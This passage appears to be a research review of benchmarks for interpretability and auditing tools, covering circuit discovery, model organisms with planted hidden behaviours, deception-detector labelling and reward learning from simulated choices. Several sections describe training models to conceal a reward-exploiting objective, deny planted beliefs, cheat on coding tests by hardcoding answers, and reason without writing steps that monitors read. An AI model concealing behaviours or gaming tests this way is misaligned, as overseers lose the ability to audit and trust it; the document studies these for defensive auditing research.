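| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

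Mueller and colleagues ran ten method variants on all three of these networks. The ranking of the variants on the built network has a Spearman correlation of about −0.03 with the ranking on GPT-2 and 0.65 with the ranking on Qwen. The rankings on the two natural models correlate at 0.47. So the ranking on the built network predicted the ranking on Qwen about as well as the GPT-2 ranking did, though correlations over ten variants are very imprecise.

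Much of the disagreement with GPT-2 comes from exact patching, which ranked first on GPT-2 and last on the built network. Without it, the correlation rises from −0.03 to about 0.35. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done poorly on the built network because they ran it on fewer examples and because it tests edges one at a time. But the scores also measure different things. On the built network, they measure whether a method finds the true edges, and on GPT-2, whether its circuits reproduce the behaviour. The comparison can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of using a built network.

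Geng and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison by running four methods on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in naturally trained models, with 30 seeds per task. They made each discovered circuit the same size as the known or human-identified one, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. For Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt, they counted valid answers instead. The "built" column averages their results for the ten InterpBench models.

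| Method | Ten built models | IOI | Greater-Than | Docstring | Acronym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 86.7% | 90.5% | 95.8% | 27.9% | 84.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 34.5% | 83.0% |
| ACDC | 97.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% | 36.0% | 85.5% |
| Edge-based SP | 98.2% | 85.6% | 99.8% | 37.2% | 33.1% |
| Known or human-identified circuit | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 34.0% | 87.7% |

EAP-IG came first on all ten built models but on only one of the four natural tasks. The narrower finding that EAP-IG beats EAP carried over better, holding on three of the four natural tasks. Edge-based SP did well on the built models but very badly on the Acronym task, possibly because the method is less suited to that task's circuits, which consist of whole attention heads.

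Geng and colleagues also tested whether the better of two equally large circuits found by the same method scores higher on faithfulness. When they replaced signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the circuit that did worse on new prompts scored higher in 8.7% of pairs on the built models and 18.0% on the natural ones. When they used zeros instead, this happened in 28.9% and 41.2% of pairs. Researchers who validated faithfulness only on built networks would therefore trust it too much. One cause of the wrong rankings is that replacing signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected failures.

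The two groups differ in tasks, models and candidate circuits, so the contrast isn't due to construction alone. Someone could isolate the effect of construction by training ordinary networks of the same size on the InterpBench tasks and running every method on both versions. Gupta and colleagues did this only for ACDC. Neither MIB nor Geng and colleagues can show whether a method finds the true circuit in a natural model.

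### Several circuits for one behaviour

A natural model may not have a single true circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. In further experiments, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The counts include any circuit that works, so some circuits may differ only by a superfluous connection.

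Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, and a language model learns many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

Evidence from language models suggests that it doesn't disappear entirely. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five models copy sequences of tokens, which were common in some runs and rare in others, and extracted 75 circuits with ACDC. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models and found that alternative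 circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) includes a theorem that two circuits with few edges in common can both be faithful. But the theorem assumes that the two sets of edges make nearly the same contribution to the output, so it doesn't show how often such pairs occur.

If natural models contain several equally good circuits, a benchmark with one correct answer will penalise a method for finding another. InterpBench makes this worse, since its strictness term trains the network not to use other routes. Different circuits can still pass the behavioural test on its models. On seven of the ten models, EAP-IG returned 25 to 30 different circuits of the same size, with an average agreement of 100%. Many of these circuits may share the edges that matter. Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection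 of each circuit node, which in one case expanded a circuit from 30 edges to 587, and many of the added edges could make no difference.

The objection applies less to missed nodes than to extra ones. In an InterpBench model, swapping a circuit node often changes the answer, and the nodes outside the circuit have too little influence to make up for it. So a method that leaves out such a node has made a mistake, however many circuits a language model may have. A high behavioural score can't rule out this kind of mistake if the answers to the test prompts don't depend on the missing node. When the circuit is known, researchers can count the errors directly. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring how far each recovered circuit is from the true one. It would be fairer to report missed and extra edges separately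 and give more weight to the missed ones.

Gupta and colleagues go further, calling InterpBench a worst-case analysis and claiming that methods that fail on it will not give faithful results on the most advanced models. This holds only if the built network is at least as easy for the method as those models are. EAP is a likely counterexample. It did poorly on InterpBench, where gradients were unusually small, yet scored 0.03 for IOI on GPT-2 and 0.01 on the much larger Llama-3.1, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Those scores measure behaviour, so EAP could still have missed true edges in these models, but its failure on InterpBench is weak grounds for rejecting it.

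Researchers can also build tests that don't assume a unique circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of the networks, they confirmed by direct ablation that the two behaviors relied on different groups of components, and their discovery procedure then detected the difference. This supports their finding that the 75 copying circuits do the same thing, because it shows that the procedure can detect real differences.

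Such comparisons still depend on how researchers measure overlap. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared circuits from two versions of a small network that predicts steps in logical proofs. The circuits seemed to share most of their attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but far fewer when ties were broken at random.

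A network built with two redundant routes would test the objection more directly. Its builders could accept either route as correct, give extra credit for finding both, and still count finding only part of each as an error.

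## Testing auditing tools on models with planted behaviours

Circuit discovery starts from a known behaviour, but someone auditing a new model has to find out whether it has unwanted behaviours and what they are. To test auditing tools, researchers train a behaviour into a model and see whether an auditor who hasn't been told about it can find it. They call the trained model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of other species.

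### Planting and hiding a behaviour

Most model organisms start as a finished chat model, which researchers then fine-tune in one of three ways:

| Method | Training data | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour | The model learns to imitate the replies |
| Synthetic documents | Invented articles or reports that describe the behaviour, or state a false fact as true | The model learns to predict the text |
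| Preference training | Pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which shows the behaviour | The reply with the behaviour becomes more likely relative to the other |

Sheshadri and colleagues used the first two methods to plant the behaviours in AuditBench. For each behaviour, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. They fine-tuned a second copy on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of a model called PRISM-4. In later tests, they told each copy that it was PRISM-4.

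Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an automated attacker to extract admissions and a second model to rewrite them to reveal nothing. Half of the models then learned to imitate the rewritten replies. The other half went through KTO, a kind of preference training that also penalised the original admissions, and these models revealed the behaviour less often.

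### The auditing game and AuditBench

The best-known test of this kind with human auditors took place in 2025. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward and conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. A team can investigate the same model only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AuditBench replaces the teams with an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like.

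Each tool is scored by comparing the agent's success rate with the tool to its success rate using chat alone. Three of the tools get the model to write something other than a normal reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In text completion, the model continues plain text with no chat format.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
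|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| One of these three tools, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it generates text. Here it often made models output descriptions of faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on those faults.

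The averages combine very different results across training methods. Text completion with the helper succeeded in 87% of runs on document-trained models that had learned to imitate the rewritten replies. It helped modestly on models trained on demonstrations, and this benefit largely disappeared after KTO. The five tools that read or alter activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the same document-trained models, but after KTO they did slightly worse than chat alone. On the hardest combination, demonstrations followed by KTO, 9 of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

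The success of text completion may be partly an artefact of how the behaviour was planted. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4's behaviour is likely to produce similar documents when it is given plain text to continue. A deployed model that developed a bad behaviour in ordinary training may never have been trained on a description of it.

The scores also depend on the agent. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. On a model that cheats at programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low score can therefore mean that the tool found nothing, or that this agent could not use what the tool found.

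### Traces of a narrow topic

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that the planted behaviours in some model organisms are easy to detect. They examined 33 organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, six to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats.

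They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the planted topic. At each of the first five tokens, they took the average difference between the activations h in the middle layer:

δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before), for token position j

They then translated this vector into words, and also added it to the organism's activations to see what it would write. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model turned a request for a joke into baking instructions. An agent based on GPT-5 used this information to guess what the fine-tuning had been for:

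| What the agent had | Found the broad aim | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the model | 82% of organisms | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. To see how this could work, suppose "cake" makes up 2% of the words in the training documents and 0.01% of ordinary text. Training minimises the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If the model raises its probability for "cake" from 0.01% to 2% everywhere, this average falls by about 0.086 in the training documents and rises by about 0.020 in ordinary text. Fine-tuning on the documents alone doesn't count the rise in ordinary text, so it doesn't penalise the model for giving "cake" a higher probability there too.

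To test the explanation, the researchers removed the difference vector from the activations of fine-tuned versions of three models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The result for ordinary text was unclear in the third, a Gemma model, because almost any such change to its activations did some harm. Broad chat training, by contrast, left little or no readable trace. A tool that finds planted behaviours by reading these traces could therefore fail on a behaviour that emerged from broad training.

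The calculation also suggests fixing this by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, so that the second effect counts. When Minder and colleagues did this with false-fact organisms, adding one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the topic. But a small Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so part of the improvement there may reflect a weaker behaviour.

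Some traces are visible in a model's outputs. Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *your model organisms might be fried*, sampled 18,584 outputs from document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen, without telling the models that they were PRISM-4. About 15% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such outputs, 41% were replies to prompts unrelated to AI or the model's identity, and about half of those replies also described the hidden behaviour as fact. AuditBench's main results use Llama models, so these percentages may not apply to them. But in the comments on the post, another team reported finding 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average with a tool that exploits such leaks. The tool generates many texts and selects those to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. This method is close to a trivial baseline for detecting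 artefacts, and it beat every tool in the original comparison.

### One behaviour, seven recipes

Model organisms trained in different ways may also differ in how often they show the planted behaviour, and a frequent behaviour should be easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for frequency in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two models with about a billion parameters each: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts.

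The researchers used seven training recipes to plant quirks. In six, they trained a finished model on demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, they repeated the preference-training stage of the model's original development with the quirk worked into part of the data, which is closer to how a real model might acquire one. They adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all the models from the first six recipes showed their quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the seventh version. Including repeats and variations, this produced 61 model organisms.

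A further 96 models were distilled variants, each made by training a fresh model on the ordinary replies of either a model organism or a model instructed to show the quirk. The fresh model always had a different base from its teacher's, because a model can absorb hidden traits from a teacher with the same base.

They tested four tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
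- Activation steering adds the average difference between organism and original to the activations, as Minder and colleagues did.
- The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into the words they favour.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes in how later layers represent information.

All four tools compared the organism with its original model. Scores varied widely between recipes for the same quirk, and the recipes' ranking depended on the quirk, the tool and sometimes the base model. Most consistently, the seventh recipe ranked last or second to last for every quirk with the activation oracle and steering. The logit lens, by contrast, worked comparatively well on the Italian-food version of that recipe.

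Distillation made the quirks much harder to read:

| Organisms | Average success of the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All seven recipes | 41.1% |
| Quirk built into the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the first generation learns from unnatural data and keeps traces of it, whereas a distilled model is trained only on the quirk as it appears in a teacher's normal replies. The source of the data also mattered, since organisms trained on submarine data regenerated by a language model were generally harder to read. Retraining the cake organisms on the same data in a different order changed little, which suggests that the differences between recipes are not mostly due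 to chance. But the cake quirk was hard to read anyway, so chance had little room to affect the results.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect here. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it clearly lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had kept the number of training documents fixed, so the planted belief could weaken as they added other text, whereas Szablewski and colleagues adjusted training to keep the quirk equally frequent. This could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, because two of the three models in the earlier experiment lost much less of the belief and their traces still faded.

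The study used small models and harmless quirks, so the size of these differences may not carry over to larger models with serious hidden behaviours. But it does show that model organisms can display the same behaviour equally often and still not be interchangeable as tests.

### Damage that makes a behaviour harder to read

Fine-tuning can also damage a model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), two organisms expressed the cake quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. The logit lens revealed words related to the quirk more often in the one that answered normally.

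Wang and colleagues propose checking, besides the behaviour itself, whether an organism keeps its original model's general knowledge, its quality in conversation and the style of its written reasoning, and whether its activations give the topic away. They measure knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and conversation with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies. For reasoning, a judge sees a solution to a maths problem and guesses whether the organism or the original wrote it. If the judge is right in a share d of cases, the score is

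score = 2(1 − d), up to a maximum of 1

so guessing at chance, d = 0.5, gives the full score.

Wang and colleagues applied the checks to 80 model organisms from Pando, an earlier collection in which each model follows a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. Pando's creators had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given answer. On average, the organisms kept 86% of the original model's conversation score, and their reasoning scored 0.47, which means the judge was right about 77% of the time. Retraining all 80 with DPO, a form of preference training, restored most of the lost quality.

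They then ran nine tools on both versions. The more an organism's knowledge and conversation had improved, the more the logit lens tended to improve at recovering the rule. The checks explained an additional 25% of the variation in the logit lens's success, a relationship too strong to be a chance result of testing nine tools.

They found a similar relationship in 19 of the organisms built by Szablewski and colleagues. The better an organism did on MMLU, the better the logit lens could read its quirk, with a correlation of 0.76. Readability also correlated with conversation (0.61) and reasoning style (0.58). With only 19 organisms, the approximate 95% interval for the MMLU correlation is 0.47 to 0.90. That interval assumes the organisms are independent, but they share three quirks and a few recipes. Part of the correlation could arise because one quirk damages the model more when planted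 and is also harder to read.

The relationship did not hold generally in a third set, which Wang and colleagues built themselves. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to make biased medical decisions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman, or choosing a low dose because the patient is Asian. They tested 163 organisms that had learned their bias well enough. The Jacobian lens revealed more in racial-bias organisms with more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less in gender-bias organisms that were better at conversation (−0.40).

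These are all correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Retraining with DPO also changes more than a model's knowledge, so something other than better knowledge may make the quirk readable.

### Errors in both directions

Minder and colleagues show that an organism can make a tool look better than it is, because narrow training leaves traces that a real case may lack. Wang and colleagues found organisms that may make a tool look worse than it is, because damage to the model seems to obscure what the tool should read. Both effects can occur in the same organism, and their sizes differ between tools. A researcher therefore can't treat a tool's score on organisms as either an upper or a lower limit on its performance on real models.

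A model organism that is harder to read is not necessarily more realistic. The distilled models were hard to read, but nobody knows whether a behaviour that emerged in ordinary training would be equally hard. The version built into the original preference training is arguably more realistic, because the way it was made resembles how behaviours emerge in ordinary training.

The two groups also give conflicting advice about mixing in other data. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible, as long as the model still learns the behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason, because it made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. One chat dataset raised the share of reasoning written as bullet lists from 1.5% to 11.1%. But their medical model organisms already had almost no readable traces, so mixing had little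 to remove. A builder can measure the traces first, add data only if they are strong, and then check whether the reasoning has changed.

Wang and colleagues prefer to average the weights of the organism with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_organism

One model with a planted age bias showed the bias as often at q = 0.8 as without averaging. The bias fell below the required level only when q was 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning improved as q decreased.

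### Behaviours that nobody planted

The most direct test of whether these results carry over is to try the tools on behaviours that were not planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such behaviours. Their system, CHIVE, gives a model real user prompts, looks for unexpected behaviour in the replies, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misjudged the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

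Nobody knows the full cause of such a behaviour, but the effect of an edit can be measured and used as the ground truth. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. "Yes" was correct if the edit shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" was correct if the shift was at most 15. The agent worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

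None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two target models. The result was the same when models from three companies served as the agent, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with earlier auditing games, where the same kinds of tools had helped. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation, so the auditor only has to notice it. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt. The tools mostly reported both the cause and the behaviour, but not that the cause led to the behaviour. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included this link in only 0.6% of cases.

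The task differed between the planted and natural cases, so the contrast isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of behaviour. An auditor of a model organism has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas this agent knew the behaviour and had to judge its cause. The agent also could not intervene on the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Some of these tools had not helped much even with planted behaviours. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any type of model.

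Running CHIVE on AuditBench's models and on the original Llama would help distinguish between the explanations. If the tools predicted the effects of edits for planted behaviours but not for natural ones, the likely explanation would be the planting, whereas if they failed on both, it would be the change of task. Until someone does this, the result is good evidence that a tool's success in auditing games does not guarantee that it will help explain natural behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether the tools can find natural behaviour that nobody has noticed.

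### Planted facts and two-step reasoning

Researchers plant facts as well as behaviours, for example to test how much a model can infer without writing down its reasoning. This matters for safety because developers hope to catch harmful plans by reading what a model writes before it acts.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four language models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They asked questions that required combining two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born. Because the facts were invented, the answers could not have been in the models' original training data. The fine-tuning data also included 450 worked examples of such combinations, and the test used 243 new ones. The models had learned the separate facts and mostly combined them correctly when they could write out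 the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Language models can sometimes make a two-step inference without writing down the steps, although the results with two invented facts might suggest that they have to write down even the simplest ones. Balesni and colleagues found this when they replaced one of the invented facts with a real one. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Averaged over 17 such datasets, the model answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing any steps. It knew the real fact in only about 65% of cases, so it combined the facts in roughly 30% of the cases where it could have.

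| Facts to combine | Immediate answers |
|---|---|
| Two invented facts, learned from separate documents | At chance |
| Two invented facts, learned from the same document | Above chance |
| Two invented facts, both in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented fact and one real fact | About 20% correct |

The positive result shows that a language model can combine facts this way. The negative result supports much less than it seemed to, because the fully invented version looked simple but was harder than the half-real one. Balesni and colleagues tried forcing the model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second. This didn't help, which ruled out one possible reason for the difficulty. They suspect that a model that has learned to answer "Hay" does not store it in a form it can use to look up the next fact.

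Later work supports the idea that the method of planting matters. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) used the half-real version of the test and found 17% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning. Two additional training objectives left accuracy between 16% and 22%, but a method that writes new facts in the form in which the model reads familiar ones raised it. The weakness also appears without fine-tuning. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained from scratch on general text began to show this kind of two-step reasoning only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Even in those runs, adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing. The fully planted test therefore gave an accurate picture of how difficult the task is for small models, but a wrong one of whether they can do it at all.

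### Labels for deception

Researchers who plant a fact in a model know the right answer, but those testing a deception detector may not know whether an example is deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve a purpose. They argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to test a detector.

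Their first problem is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without having any idea what its owner believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably learned a similar reflex. Suppose that 60 of 100 transcripts labelled "deceptive" show only such reflexes. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag the other 40 and seem to miss most cases, while a detector that only recognised the trigger could score higher.

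The second problem is that the model may be role-playing. In one test, a model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has reason to lie to the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro did lie, but it also described its posture and facial expression as a novelist would. When asked who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they think its answers are better described as mistakes than as lies.

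Model organisms do not remove these problems. Fine-tuning a model on lies teaches it to produce false statements, but it might do so only by reflex. Researchers can instead plant a belief using synthetic documents, then train the model to deny it. They still have to check that the model holds the belief, with the same imperfect methods as for any other model. This training makes the check harder because the model's answers no longer reveal what it believes. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For instance, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman may give different advice, even if it never says why.

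When a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, the example can be labelled clearly. But a detector tested only on such examples may have learned to recognise the stated intention, in which case it would miss a model that deceives without writing down its plan. Natural examples are also hard to label, because an apparently deceptive act usually has several other possible explanations.

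When researchers test an auditing tool on a model with a planted behaviour, the known truth covers only what the model's builder has verified. For example, a builder who knows that a model gives wrong answers to a user named Alice can test whether a tool finds that behaviour. To call the same experiment a test of deception detection, the builder would also need evidence about the model's beliefs and aims.

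### What to measure before using an organism

The builder first has to decide what the organism is for. *three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) and the discussion below it distinguish worst-case organisms, which should be at least as hard to deal with as any real case, from organisms that should resemble the real case. A worst-case organism can be unrealistic as long as it is hard in the relevant way. For one that should resemble a real model, the builder should make the following measurements on both the organism and its original:

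| Measurement | How to make it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour when it should appear | New prompts that contain the trigger | The rate differs between organisms under comparison |
| Behaviour when it should not appear | The same prompts without the trigger | The behaviour appears anyway |
| Admissions | Direct questions, and replies whose first words the auditor supplies | The model describes its behaviour to anyone who asks |
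| Abilities | Knowledge, conversation, following instructions | Any clear drop from the original |
| Written reasoning | A judge guesses which model wrote it | The judge does much better than chance |
| Traces in activations | Average difference from the original on unrelated text, translated into words | The words reveal the planted topic |
| Leaks | Many outputs on unrelated prompts, with and without the usual system prompt | Names or phrases from the training data |

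A knowledge test alone is not enough to show that planting a behaviour left the rest of a model intact. Tan and colleagues found that most of the published organisms they examined did well on MMLU, but none stayed close to its original model on every measure. The organisms followed instructions less reliably and had less consistent preferences between options. One Qwen model from AuditBench used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explains the drop. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, but agreed that overly conspicuous quirks are a problem for tests of auditing.

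Nobody has established how large a drop is acceptable. Tan et al. and Wang et al. both warn against training organisms to score well on the checks, since a model could pass them all and still differ from a real one in some way nobody measured. Builders can reduce this risk by planting each behaviour with several recipes, including distillation and, where the original training data is public, the model's own preference training. If a tool beats chat alone on all of them, its success is less likely to depend on artifacts of any one recipe. Builders should then run the same tool on some behaviours that nobody planted, using the effects of prompt edits as the ground truth.

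## Learning rewards from simulated human choices

Reward learning tries to give a model the right goal. The usual method is to ask people which of two outputs they prefer and train a reward model on their answers. Researchers can't directly observe a person's true reward, so they often test the method on simulated people. A simulated person may be a formula, a prompted language model or a gold reward model (a trained reward model whose scores are treated as the truth).

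### The noisy chooser

The usual formula assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher reward, but sometimes choose the other one:

P(a over b) = exp(k R(a)) / (exp(k R(a)) + exp(k R(b)))

R is the reward and k measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At k = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as k grows the better option wins almost every time. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(k R(a)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R(a) − R(b)))), so only the difference in reward matters. For rewards of 2 and 1:

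- k = 1: 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 73%
- k = 3: 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 95%

To learn a reward, the researcher uses the formula to look for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The researcher can't determine both k and the size of the rewards from choices alone, since rewards of 6 and 3 at k = 1 also give 95%.

Researchers still simulate people this way. In *DxHF* (2025), a language model scores two texts, the formula turns the scores into a choice, and different values of k stand for different annotators.

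The test becomes circular when it uses the same formula to generate the choices and to fit the reward. Suppose options a, b and c have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and k = 1. Under the formula, the simulated person chooses a over b 73% of the time, b over c 73%, and a over c 88%. With enough choices, fitting the formula recovers the gap of 1 between a and b and between b and c. This checks the code and shows how many comparisons the method needs, but it can't show whether real people choose this way.

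Now suppose a person always knows which option is better but presses the wrong button 27% of the time, so all three percentages are 73%. The fitted formula gives two equal gaps of about 0.68 and wrongly predicts 66%, 66% and 80%, however much data there is. This person would also make the same choices if the true rewards were 100, 1 and 0. In that case, a coin toss between a and c would be worth 50 and b would be worth 1, but the fitted reward would give them exactly the same value.

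### Small environments with a written-in reward

A learning algorithm can fail for many reasons, even with a perfect teacher. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces small environments that each test one ability, to separate these reasons.

| Task | Set-up | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | A safe route to a reward of 1, or a shortcut that leads equally often to that reward or to −100 | Handling chance |
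| EarlyTerm | Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other, and the agent can end the episode early | Bias towards long or short episodes |
| Branching | Ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time | Exploration |
| InitShift | The learner starts in a place that the expert's demonstrations never cover | Coping with new situations |

The EarlyTerm task has two versions, one that gives a reward of +1 at every step and one that gives −1. Of three tested implementations of GAIL, an algorithm that imitates an expert, two matched the expert in the first version but did worse than random in the second, because they were biased towards prolonging episodes. The third had the opposite bias. Testing on either version alone would have made a biased implementation look excellent.

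An algorithm that learns from comparisons did worse on the Branching task than algorithms that learn from demonstrations. An agent acting at random finds the right path only once in 1,024 attempts, and a teacher can't prefer a path that never comes up. Of the three changes to the algorithm that Freire and colleagues tried, adding 10% random actions when collecting samples for comparison gave the most stable results. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour helped on Branching but did badly on two tasks with many possible states, probably because the agent explored too much.

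These tests took their comparisons from the true reward and their demonstrations from an optimal expert, so human error did not contribute to the failures.

### Simulated teachers who err

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) added imperfect teachers. Each teacher compares two short clips of a simulated robot by adding up the true reward in each clip.

| Teacher | How it chooses |
|---|---|
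| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | Follows the noisy-choice formula with k = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the wrong clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the Myopic teacher's total weight.

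Lee and colleagues compared two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE, which three of the four researchers had developed, did better in most environments. Both methods worked fairly well when the labels were correct but often poorly with the Stoc and Mistake teachers. On the harder walking task, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. One possible reason is that the Oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and its label doesn't show how small the difference is.

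Each teacher differs from the Oracle in only one way, so the benchmark can miss interactions between, say, mistakes and short memory. All six also judge clips only by the rewards in them.

Later comparisons with people showed that the choice of teacher can change how methods rank. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that older methods did better with scripted teachers than with people on some easy tasks. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), a method called PT+CQL did much worse with a scripted teacher than with people, while two others performed similarly with both. A comparison using only the scripted teacher would therefore have ranked PT+CQL too low.

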